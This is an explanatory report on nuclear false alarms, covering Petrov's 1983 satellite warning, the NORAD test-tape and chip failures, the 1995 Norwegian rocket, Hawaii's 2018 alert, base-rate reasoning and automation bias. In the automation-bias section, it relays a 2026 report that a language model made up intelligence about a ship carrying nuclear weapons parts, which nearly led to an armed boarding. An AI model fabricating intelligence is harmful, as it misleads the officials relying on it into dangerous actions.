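The side-on view normally kept reflected sunlight out of the sensors, and Forden and colleagues proposed an explanation for why it failed to do so. High clouds over Malmstrom would have been above most of the air that absorbs sunlight, so the light they reflected would have reached the satellite much less weakened. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors and sent many times more light towards the sensors.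 As the sun's angle changed, different clouds would have begun to reflect light this way, and the computer would have counted each bright patch as another launch.

The satellite's position can be calculated, but the clouds are a guess, as Forden and colleagues said, though a good one. Their explanation fits the official investigation, which, according to Podvig, found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. It also fits the repairs that followed.

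If that explanation is right, the five reports had one cause, so the second siren should have added very little to anyone's confidence in the first. The computer instead raised the alert by a level as the number of reports rose.

### Did he withhold the warning?

Many accounts say that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* says he decided not to report it, while NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says he flagged it as a false alarm. A single BBC News article gives both versions, first saying that Petrov "decided not to report" the launches and later that he phoned headquarters to report a malfunction. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that he "took no action".

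Separating the computer's alarm from Petrov's assessment of it resolves most of the conflict. The alarm went up the chain automatically. Podvig thought it had probably reached the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military command, and Forden and colleagues noted that the General Staff seemed to have been calling Petrov for more information. Petrov could not have hidden an alarm that his superiors already had, but he withheld his confirmation and instead reported that the alarm was false.

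Whether Petrov broke his orders is less clear. He told the BBC that his instructions clearly required the duty officer to decide on the basis of the computer readouts, and that the visual operators were only a support service. By that standard he should have confirmed the attack. But Forden and colleagues described his centre's job as validating the satellites' warnings, which he could do only if he was allowed to reject them. The army later reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook, not for his judgment. That doesn't settle the question, because the army may have seen no breach, or may have avoided the charge because it would have been absurd to punish him for disobeying a false alarm.

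The instructions also set no time limit. Petrov remembered no rule about how long he could think, but he knew that every second he took left someone else less time. According to Russia Matters, he had ten minutes to decide. According to the Sun Journal, the leaders in the Kremlin had about twelve minutes to wake up, reach their phones and choose a response.

### How good were his reasons?

Petrov gave several reasons over the years, and they are not equally good.

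The reason he repeated most often was that five missiles were too few. His training had taught him that an American first strike would involve hundreds. He was right about American plans, since five missiles from Montana would have destroyed very little and given the Soviet Union every reason to retaliate with the rest of its force. But the screen showed five only because of how sunlight happened to hit the clouds. If more patches of cloud had caught the sun, it might have shown fifty launches, and the same reasoning would have led him to confirm the attack.

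The visual check was probably the best evidence he had. The operators interpreted the satellite's data independently of the software, so they could catch a software mistake, which is what the investigators found. The check would not have satisfied the American two-sensor rule, because the data came from the same satellite. The weight it deserved depends on how reliably the operators could have seen a real launch with the sun directly behind the missile field, and nobody has published an answer to that.

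Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new, had known faults and had produced false alarms before. Since real attacks are so much rarer than false alarms, his distrust was a sound starting point. More unusually, he told the BBC he doubted that a target could have passed all 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly under those conditions. He had worked on the algorithms, so this may have been expert knowledge. But distrusting a warning because it is clear would be dangerous as a general rule, since the clearest warnings of a real attack would then look the most suspicious.

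Some accounts add that the ground radars showed no missiles. Russia Matters listed this among Petrov's reasons, and so did Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), while noting that the radars would have picked up missiles only minutes later. If Petrov decided within five minutes, this cannot have been a good reason, because the radar screens would have been just as empty with five real missiles on the way. The lack of radar detections became informative some ten minutes after his call, and it may have been added to his reasons in retrospect.

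None of this made him certain. He told the BBC that he had put the odds at 50-50, and in 2004 he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure. But he told headquarters in a firm voice that it was a false alarm, so his superiors heard a more confident judgment than the one he held. To report accurately, he would have had to say that the computer showed an attack, the picture did not, and he could not tell which was correct.

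Petrov's decision to report a false alarm can be defended even if a real attack was equally likely, because wrongly confirming an attack would have been worse than wrongly dismissing one. If he had dismissed a real attack, the radars would have revealed his mistake before the warheads landed, and much of the Soviet force would have survived to retaliate. Confirming a false alarm would have pushed frightened leaders towards an irreversible decision. Petrov does not seem to have reasoned this way. He told the BBC he knew that "nobody would be able to correct my mistake", and described "a funny feeling in my gut" to Hoffman.

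Petrov thought it was lucky that he was on duty. He said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and the others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. Nobody can test whether his education made the difference, and one earlier incident counts against it. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reported that all but one recognised the order as an error and did not carry it out. The officers there were also professional soldiers, although they did not have to decide whether an attack was under way.

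### The people above him

Petrov could not launch anything. His centre belonged to a division that operated the satellites, and its reports went to the command post of the early-warning army, which also received data from the radars. The command post added its own assessment and passed the result to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, which warned the General Staff. Only the General Staff could start the procedure for using nuclear weapons.

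Podvig has described how that procedure worked in the late Soviet period. His description may not match September 1983 in every detail, since Forden and colleagues thought it was unclear who held launch authority then.

Once the General Staff had validated an alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call over a secure network named Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig considered it almost certain that the general secretary, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone. If the participants agreed, they would use briefcase terminals known as Cheget to send what Podvig called a preliminary command.

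In peacetime the Soviet system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connected the channels through which such an order could travel, but did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only after that could the leaders order a launch, and they could still decide against it. A Soviet weapons official told Podvig that the leaders might not have responded to a single nuclear explosion if they thought it was an accident. The Soviet Union also built a backup, Perimeter, in case an attack killed the leaders before they could give the order.

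This arrangement followed from a strategy chosen in the late 1960s, when a high-level commission considered launch on warning and recommended riding out an attack instead. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet planners needed only a fraction of their force to be sure of hitting a fairly small set of targets afterwards. Geography also favoured this strategy, because the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had no radars far in front of its own territory. Satellites could report a launch early, but in Podvig's view they did not give Soviet leaders more time to decide, presumably because confirmation still had to wait for radars at home.

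In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to prepare for a faster response, which Podvig called "launch from under attack". Soviet missiles would leave their silos during the attack, but only after the first warheads had exploded. The similar American term "launch under attack" means something different.

### Would they have launched?

The argument that Petrov prevented a war starts with the fear in Moscow. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, told the Baltimore Sun in 2003, in remarks that RFE/RL repeated, that the danger was Soviet leaders thinking the Americans might attack and "we better attack first". Blair thought launch on warning had become central to the Soviet posture. He believed that leaders who were told an attack had begun, with only a couple of minutes to respond, would have decided to retaliate. On this view, if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, a trained officer's judgment would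 have supported the computer's warning, and his superiors, who knew less about the satellites than he did, would have had little basis for overruling him.

Podvig thought a catastrophic outcome "extremely unlikely". Alarms from the warning system reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and he found no evidence that anyone there was preparing to treat this one as real or to act on it. Three more command centres would have assessed the alarm after Petrov. If all of them had got it wrong, the most drastic likely step was a preliminary command. Everyone would then have waited for explosions, and there would have been none.

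Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar point in 2006, when a citizens' group honoured Petrov in New York. It said that neither country would even consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of data from a single system. Because the mission had an obvious interest in saying this, its statement deserves less weight than Podvig's analysis.

The timing also supports the sceptics. If Petrov had confirmed the attack after five minutes, the radars would have detected no warheads about ten minutes later, when they should have detected five. To start a war over this alarm, the leaders would have had to abandon a procedure designed to make them wait. They would have had to assemble, believe the report and order a launch within those ten minutes, or disregard the radars afterwards.

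Soviet leaders could have launched on warning alone. Podvig acknowledged that their system technically allowed it, although he considered it extremely risky for the Soviet Union. The known details of the procedure come from people who designed it or served in it, and no Soviet leader ever had to follow it during what looked like an American attack. Kalugin's remark is weaker evidence of the danger than it seems, because he was describing a first strike out of fear, and according to Podvig the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike against American nuclear forces. But a leadership that had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise attack might not have waited calmly, and a preliminary command would have removed one of the physical barriers to a launch.

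The evidence suggests that Petrov would probably not have started a nuclear war if he had reported the attack as real. He would have made one more likely, but nobody can estimate by how much with any confidence. He was one of several safeguards, and the later ones were never needed because he reported a false alarm. His decision was justified whether or not it prevented a war, since he had to make it without knowing what the people above him would do.

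The sceptical case rests on the Soviet habit of waiting for explosions, so it is little reassurance about other systems. The American option to launch before impact does not include that wait, and Russia may no longer require it either. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way, and the 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspected that the wording was partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain and that the basic procedure had not changed.

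### What happened to the system and to Petrov

A high-level Soviet commission investigated the alarm and reported to the minister of defence. According to the Sun Journal, the commission found many other faults in Oko and blamed technicians in Moldova who had assembled some of the computers, after which the work moved to Ukraine.

Programmers rewrote the software to filter out reflections. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a backup satellite in geostationary orbit above the eastern Atlantic. It viewed the American missile fields from a very different direction, so the sun could not produce the same reflection in both satellites at once. These changes addressed the cause of the alarm much better than any new instruction to duty officers could have. But by 2000 most of the Oko satellites had failed or were drifting, and the US Congressional Budget Office estimated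 that the remaining ones could watch the missile fields for no more than 17 hours a day.

Votintsev praised Petrov straight after the incident, and Petrov said he was promised a reward. Investigators then pressed him about why he had not filled in his log during the incident, when he had been holding the intercom in one hand and the telephone in the other. He received a reprimand and no reward, and he came to believe that the investigators wanted to blame human error for the faults of a system that had gone into service too soon. He said in 2004 that if he had been rewarded, someone else "would have had to take the rap", probably the influential scientists who had designed the system.

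Accounts of his later career differ. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* says that his superiors, embarrassed by the faults he had exposed, denied him promotion and reassigned him. RFE/RL reported that he later had a nervous breakdown. Petrov agreed that he was never promoted again but denied that anyone had persecuted him, and said he had kept commanding shifts in the bunker. He left the military in 1984, worked on satellites as a civilian, and retired in 1993 to look after his sick wife. When she died, he had to borrow money for the funeral, and he worked as a security guard on a building site to pay it back.

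Petrov disliked the title newspapers gave him. When TIME called him in 2015 and mentioned heroism, he answered, "Nonsense! I was just doing my job." In 2007, while in the United States to film a documentary, he spent two days at a former Minuteman missile site in South Dakota. He died near Moscow in May 2017, but the news did not become widely known for about four months.

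## What stopped the other false alarms?

Most of the known false missile warnings ended within minutes, because officers compared them with sensors or other information that the fault had not affected. None led to a launch. Two went further than the rest. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket caused an alarm that reached President Boris Yeltsin of Russia, and in January 2018 officials warned people in Hawaii of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct the alert. Analysts disagree about whether this history shows that the safeguards are strong or that they have not yet been tested by a bad enough combination of faults.

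| Alarm | Fault | How far it went | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland, October 1960 | Radar mistook echoes from the moon for missiles | NORAD | Short, but no firm figure | The political situation, by the usual account |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test attack appeared on live screens | One level below the president | 6 to 8 minutes | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
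| NORAD, June 1980 | Faulty chip changed zeros to twos | One level below the president | Officers judged it false within minutes | Sensors showed nothing, and the screens disagreed |
| Russia, January 1995 | Radar crew did not know about a research rocket | The president | Minutes | The rocket's path led away from Russia |
| Hawaii, January 2018 | Officer mistook a drill for an attack | The public | 38 minutes | The military had detected no launch |

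### How often officers check for an attack

The best statistics come from 1980, when two false alarms in one week led the Senate Armed Services Committee to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of emergency conference. Duty officers at the command posts held a missile display conference to look at unusual data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A missile attack conference added the president, and by October 1980 nobody had called one.

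In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 for possible threats. About every five days in 1979, and every two or three days in early 1980, officers had to consider whether an attack might have begun. Sensors that miss no launches also detect many other heat sources that someone has to rule out.

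Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in those eighteen months. Two concerned the test scenario and the chip. Another began with a phone call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 to William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The Pentagon's war room told Odom that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he said the experience had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". A radar had in fact picked up part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

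The fourth conference, on the night of 14 March 1980, concerned real missiles that Soviet forces had fired from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of their training. The warning system projects a "fan" of places where a missile might land, and one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, when officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought the procedures had worked well. According to his times, SAC had changed the readiness of its forces as a precaution two minutes before this formal assessment began.

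### The moon over Greenland

In October 1960 a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Officers quickly realized the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records.

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. The equipment can wrongly match the echo to one of those later pulses and place the moon thousands of kilometres away instead of hundreds of thousands.

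According to an often-repeated account, a senior officer at NORAD asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting. This was good evidence against an attack, and a radar fault could not have affected it. It was also lucky, because if Khrushchev had been in Moscow, they would have learned almost nothing from the answer.

### A test attack on live screens

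On 9 November 1979 the screens in NORAD's command post, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a test scenario. NORAD was developing software for a new computer system, 427M, on the same machines it used to watch for missiles. Its staff had asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials had refused for lack of funds.

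The scenario was realistic enough that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it was false. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) pointed out that, unlike the false warnings operators had seen before, it looked like an all-out attack on command posts, bombers and missile silos.

Officers checked the alarm against the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected no missiles. The satellites and some of the radars sent their data to NORAD and also directly to SAC and the Pentagon, where officers could read it without going through NORAD's computers. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained this to Carter in a memo that Odom forwarded with a covering note (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within sixty seconds, officers had noticed contradictions that could not have existed in a real mass attack. According to Brown, the threat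 assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's own formal assessment.

By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Carter was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews also went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. But Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but Carter could easily have checked what he said. Bomber crews did start their engines during another false alarm in June 1980, and later writers may have confused the two.

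Brown assured Carter that a new rule about connecting the test computer had eliminated the chance of a repeat, but NORAD's investigators could not reproduce the exact failure after four months of tests. In March, less than three months before the next alarm, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both, but that "stringent safeguards" would prevent another such incident.

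### The chip that wrote twos

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers phoned NORAD, where nobody had seen a launch, but the duty controller still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Then SAC's display showed a Soviet ICBM attack, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

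The fault was in a safety feature that continuously sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip in the equipment that assembled the messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens showed no attack, and its officers could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

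Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Officers gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and SAC and the Pentagon were seeing different attacks. Only the first would have helped much if every command post had received a realistic test scenario.

Stopping the response took longer than identifying the error. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically set off other precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The president's airborne command post had also taxied into position, according to a fact sheet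 that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded.

On 6 June NORAD's engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. SAC and the Pentagon received another false warning of an attack, and the bomber crews started their engines again. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference, which is probably a mistake. A White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), put the response below that level, and Hart and Goldwater did not list it either. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, mentions a small version of the same event on 28 May.

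NORAD then changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. It added software to check outgoing messages for errors, and a display that showed its officers what they were sending. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. These changes dealt with the cause more directly than replacing the chip would have.

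A famous story about the November alarm may actually describe this one. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the calls to 9 November 1979.

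But the hour fits 3 June 1980, and 2,200 is the kind of number that a chip turning zeros into twos would produce. Odom also listened to the Pentagon's conference call that night and described it as "eerie", according to the National Security Archive. The date remains uncertain, though, because the chip fault does not explain the figure of 250, and Gates was retelling someone else's memory and blamed exercise tapes. On either date, it is less reassuring that the formal conference stopped one level below the president, because Brzezinski was getting ready to call Carter outside it.

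### The alarms that reached Yeltsin and the public

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like the start of an American attack. A single missile from a submarine could plausibly have been meant to blind the radars before the main strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm ended when the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia.

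Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) notes that Yeltsin said afterwards the launch had led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system. This is the clearest case of a false alarm reaching a national leader, but the evidence that he activated the system is his own statement, and activating it is some way from ordering a launch. A phone call passing the notice on to the radar station would have prevented the alarm. Better radar would not have helped, because the radar had correctly detected a large rocket.

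In Hawaii, the false alarm went to the public, not to anyone who could fire a missile. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill during a shift change. The drill's recorded message included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill." Federal Communications Commission investigators reported that one officer mistook it for a real warning and sent an alert to phones and broadcasters across the state. He had to confirm his choice in the software, but nobody else had to approve it.

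State officials learned from the military within a few minutes that there was no missile. They still took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because the agency had not prepared a message for cancelling a false alert. The military's warning system worked properly throughout, but the people receiving the alert had no access to it and had to decide where to shelter based on false information.

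### The dispute over near misses

The French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed the alleged nuclear close calls in a 2017 article, *"On the Brink"—Really?*, and concluded that their danger had been exaggerated. Chambers and colleagues cited him for the claim that people had correctly identified all past false missile warnings before a president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They thought a massive American launch was extremely unlikely when there was no real threat, because analysts consider the international situation when they interpret the data, two kinds of sensor have to agree, and a conference compares several sources. Even a president who received a mistaken assessment, they argued, would rarely have a good reason to launch all the ICBMs.

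Hart and Goldwater had reached a similar view in 1980. They wrote that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines' errors. GAO wrote a year later that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". These statements are compatible, because a crisis can begin without anyone preparing to launch. After the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet officers saw American forces going on alert and went on alert themselves. An official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

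Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, drew much less comfort from the same events in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He treated them as "normal accidents", which complicated systems with closely connected parts will sometimes produce however careful their operators are. The alarms might have ended worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when nervous officers could have launched the bombers. Sagan also thought that officials learned too little, because they blamed a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape instead of asking why one small failure could show a false nuclear attack on the screens of several command posts.

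Much of this dispute depends on whether the checks were independent of each other. In November 1979 several screens showed the same attack, but they all got their data from NORAD, so their agreement wasn't independent confirmation. In June 1980 the chip happened to send different numbers to different places, and the disagreement helped expose the error. That clue would have been missing if the chip had sent everyone the same number.

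The sensors were a better check, but they were less independent than the two-sensor rule suggests. Hart and Goldwater explained that the radars able to confirm a Soviet ICBM attack reported only to NORAD, which passed its analysis to the SAC and Pentagon command posts. Officers there could see the satellite data directly, but they received radar evidence of ICBMs only through NORAD's computers. The satellites exposed the alarms as false by detecting nothing, which is reassuring only if officers know the satellites are working.

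In peacetime, the international situation can give officers a good reason to doubt an alarm, as Khrushchev's visit to New York did. It is a weaker check during a war or serious crisis, when a check matters most, because it then makes the same alarm more believable, whether or not the alarm is true. Chambers and colleagues partly accepted this, since they thought the greater danger was a misjudgment in the middle of a conflict. They also noted that a third party might now hack the warning system and insert false data. A competent hacker would presumably choose more plausible numbers than those the chip produced.

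There is good evidence for Sagan's claim that safety measures can create new faults. Because of the line-checking messages, a broken chip produced a false warning of an attack, and the attempt to diagnose the chip caused the alarm of 6 June. After the three incidents of May and June 1980, officials were also less confident than their public statements suggested. Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and that some unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert, though he insisted that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irretrievable action. In July he reported that NORAD could no longer make the suspect chip fail in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

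NORAD eventually got its separate $16 million test facility. In 1985 GAO told Congress that the earlier false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of that testimony, false events had still not stopped. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not set off any alerts. This partly supports the optimists, since the repairs seem to have reduced the consequences of faults without ending them.

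A record of no false alarm getting past all the checks proves little about how reliable those checks were. If every alarm had the same chance, *p*, of getting past them, the chance that none would in *n* alarms is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted, *p* could be as high as 53 percent and there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record. With all 147 display conferences about possible threats, *p* could be 2 percent by the same standard. The real chance was probably far lower, since many of those alarms must have been easy to dismiss, but the case for a low figure has to come from how the checks work.

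The list of known cases is also a biased sample. If a false alarm had caused a nuclear war, nobody would be compiling the list. Secrecy and poor records hide other cases. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that its equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept count before June 1980. But the list also underrepresents minor alarms, because one that an officer dismissed in ten seconds rarely gets into a history book. The famous cases therefore probably make the typical false alarm look more frightening than it was.

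One case that Sagan uncovered comes closer than the others to testing the system in a crisis. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban Missile Crisis, operators at a radar station in Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The question was settled when the expected time of impact passed without a nuclear explosion. A single missile would probably not have led to an American launch anyway.

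## How well can people judge an attack warning in minutes?

People can judge a warning well in a few minutes if they know how often such warnings are false and can check it against evidence that the same fault could not have affected. Experiments suggest that they often neglect both, especially when a machine has already given them an answer. Other studies have put volunteers in the president's place, but they mostly test which response people choose, not whether they can tell a real attack from a false alarm.

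### What one alarm is worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows how often real attacks would come. Suppose a warning system produces a serious false alarm once every 2 years, a real attack comes once every 1,000 years, and the system never misses an attack. Over 1,000 years, officers would see 500 false alarms and one real one, so the odds that any one alarm is real are 1 to 500.

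Suppose a second sensor confirms 99 percent of real attacks and 0.1 percent of false alarms. It is then 990 times as likely to confirm a real attack as a false one, so its confirmation multiplies the odds by 990:

(1 ÷ 500) × (0.99 ÷ 0.001) = 990 ÷ 500 ≈ 2

One extra sensor has greatly raised the odds that the attack is real, to about 2 to 1. But a president who launched now would still have about a one in three chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

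The multiplication is valid only if the two sensors fail independently. If the fault behind the first alarm also triggers the second sensor, the odds of a real attack stay at 1 to 500. Even if only one false alarm in ten came from a fault that fooled both sensors, the odds after confirmation would be about 1 to 50 instead of 2 to 1. Making either sensor more accurate would hardly improve those odds.

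A crisis makes an attack more likely before any sensor reports one. If the expected rate of attacks rises to one in 10 years, the odds that a single alarm signals a real attack are 1 to 5.

| Odds that the attack is real | Quiet times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1 to 500 | 1 to 5 |
| Independent sensor confirms it | 2 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| Sensor with the same fault confirms it | 1 to 500 | 1 to 5 |
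| Independent sensor detects nothing | 1 to 50,000 | 1 to 500 |

The last row is a good argument for waiting for the radars. In a crisis, if a working radar detected nothing, the odds of a real attack would fall to what they are after a single alarm in quiet times. But in Blair's timeline, waiting for the radars could use up most of the president's seven minutes.

A real crisis would probably also produce more false alarms, because forces move around, run exercises and watch each other more closely. If false alarms also became ten times as frequent, the odds after one alarm would be 1 to 50. Two officers who guessed differently about these rates could reach opposite conclusions from the same data, even if both reasoned correctly.

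### Why context helped Petrov

Petrov's best-known reasons for doubting the alarm were that the satellite system was unreliable and that five missiles were too few for a first strike. Both depended on knowledge he had before the alarm. An error-prone system produces more false alarms, so each alarm is weaker evidence of an attack. If real first strikes involve hundreds of missiles, a report of five is more likely to come from a fault.

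Another officer using the same method that night could have reached the opposite conclusion. If he took Moscow's fear of a surprise attack seriously, he would have started out thinking an attack much more likely than Petrov did, and the same siren might have convinced him that one was under way. He might also have counted the tension twice, once in judging how likely an attack was and again in feeling that the alarm fitted the situation.

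An officer judging a warning cannot ignore a crisis, because an attack is more likely during one. Only independent evidence can show whether the warning is true.

Trained people often ignore the starting odds. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, asked 60 doctors and medical students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test for it wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 2 percent chance of having the disease, but only 11 of the 60 got this right and 27 answered 95 percent, even though they had no deadline and faced no threat.

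Replacing percentages with counts can help people judge probabilities. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995), this change raised the share of correct answers to similar problems from 16 to 46 percent. A warning officer could apply this in one sentence by telling the president how many earlier alarms had looked like this one and how many of them had been real.

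### When a machine has already given the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warned that in a nuclear crisis this bias could lead operators to defer to the warning system instead of using their own judgment. An apparent nuclear attack would be new to everyone on duty, and the paper also pointed out that rule-based automation works well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones.

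The classic experiments come from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the problems it failed to mention, while students without it missed about 3 percent of them. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed the aid about 65 percent of the time.

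Professional pilots did no better at rejecting a false warning. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave airline pilots in a simulator a false message that an engine was on fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed a healthy engine and the pilots later said that a message alone would not be enough. About two-thirds remembered another sign of fire that had not been there. This is a reason for caution when reconstructing a false alarm from the memories of people who believed it.

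In a 2000 experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid missed and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events. A second person who relies on the same screen may therefore repeat the first person's mistake.

Petrov's crew went back to the raw satellite picture, and NORAD's officers went back to the sensors, so automation bias is not inevitable. Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, a Japanese magazine article, relays a September 2026 CNN report of a more recent case, in which American forces believed a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts. Armed troops had already taken off to board the ship, and the operation was minutes from starting, when officials who were still checking the intelligence found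 that a language model had made it up. The check worked because it continued after the aircraft had left, but a president could not usefully keep checking after launching missiles.

A short deadline makes such checking less likely. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, studied people choosing between gambles. People mostly worked faster when they had 25 seconds to choose, and with 15 seconds they also looked at less of the information and changed how they compared the gambles. This was not necessarily a mistake, because in the researchers' computer simulations a simple rule that someone had time to finish often beat a thorough method cut off halfway. This result favours giving warning officers a short list of checks agreed in advance, provided the list includes the evidence most likely to expose a false alarm.

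### The airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming in to attack. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that the ship's radar and computer system, Aegis, had worked properly. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code.

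Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first learning of a possible threat. His ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. Iranian F-14s used the same airfield as the airliner, and intelligence had warned of possible attacks around the American 4 July holiday. The crew also knew that the year before, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had failed to defend it against an Iraqi jet, which hit it with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

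Several small errors then made the airliner seem more like an attacker. An operator reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield. Someone looked through a list of civilian flights and missed this one. The ship sent ten radio challenges, seven of them on a military frequency the airliner could not receive. One officer said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged him. But other crew members were calling out that it was descending and speeding up.

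Fogarty blamed stress and what he called "scenario fulfillment". He thought that once the crew had heard "F-14", some of them unconsciously altered what they read to fit an attack. *The Vincennes Incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995) proposed a less psychological explanation. The computer network had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old number for a distant American jet, which really was descending. Someone who asked about the old number would have received correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. Either explanation may be true, or both may be partly true.

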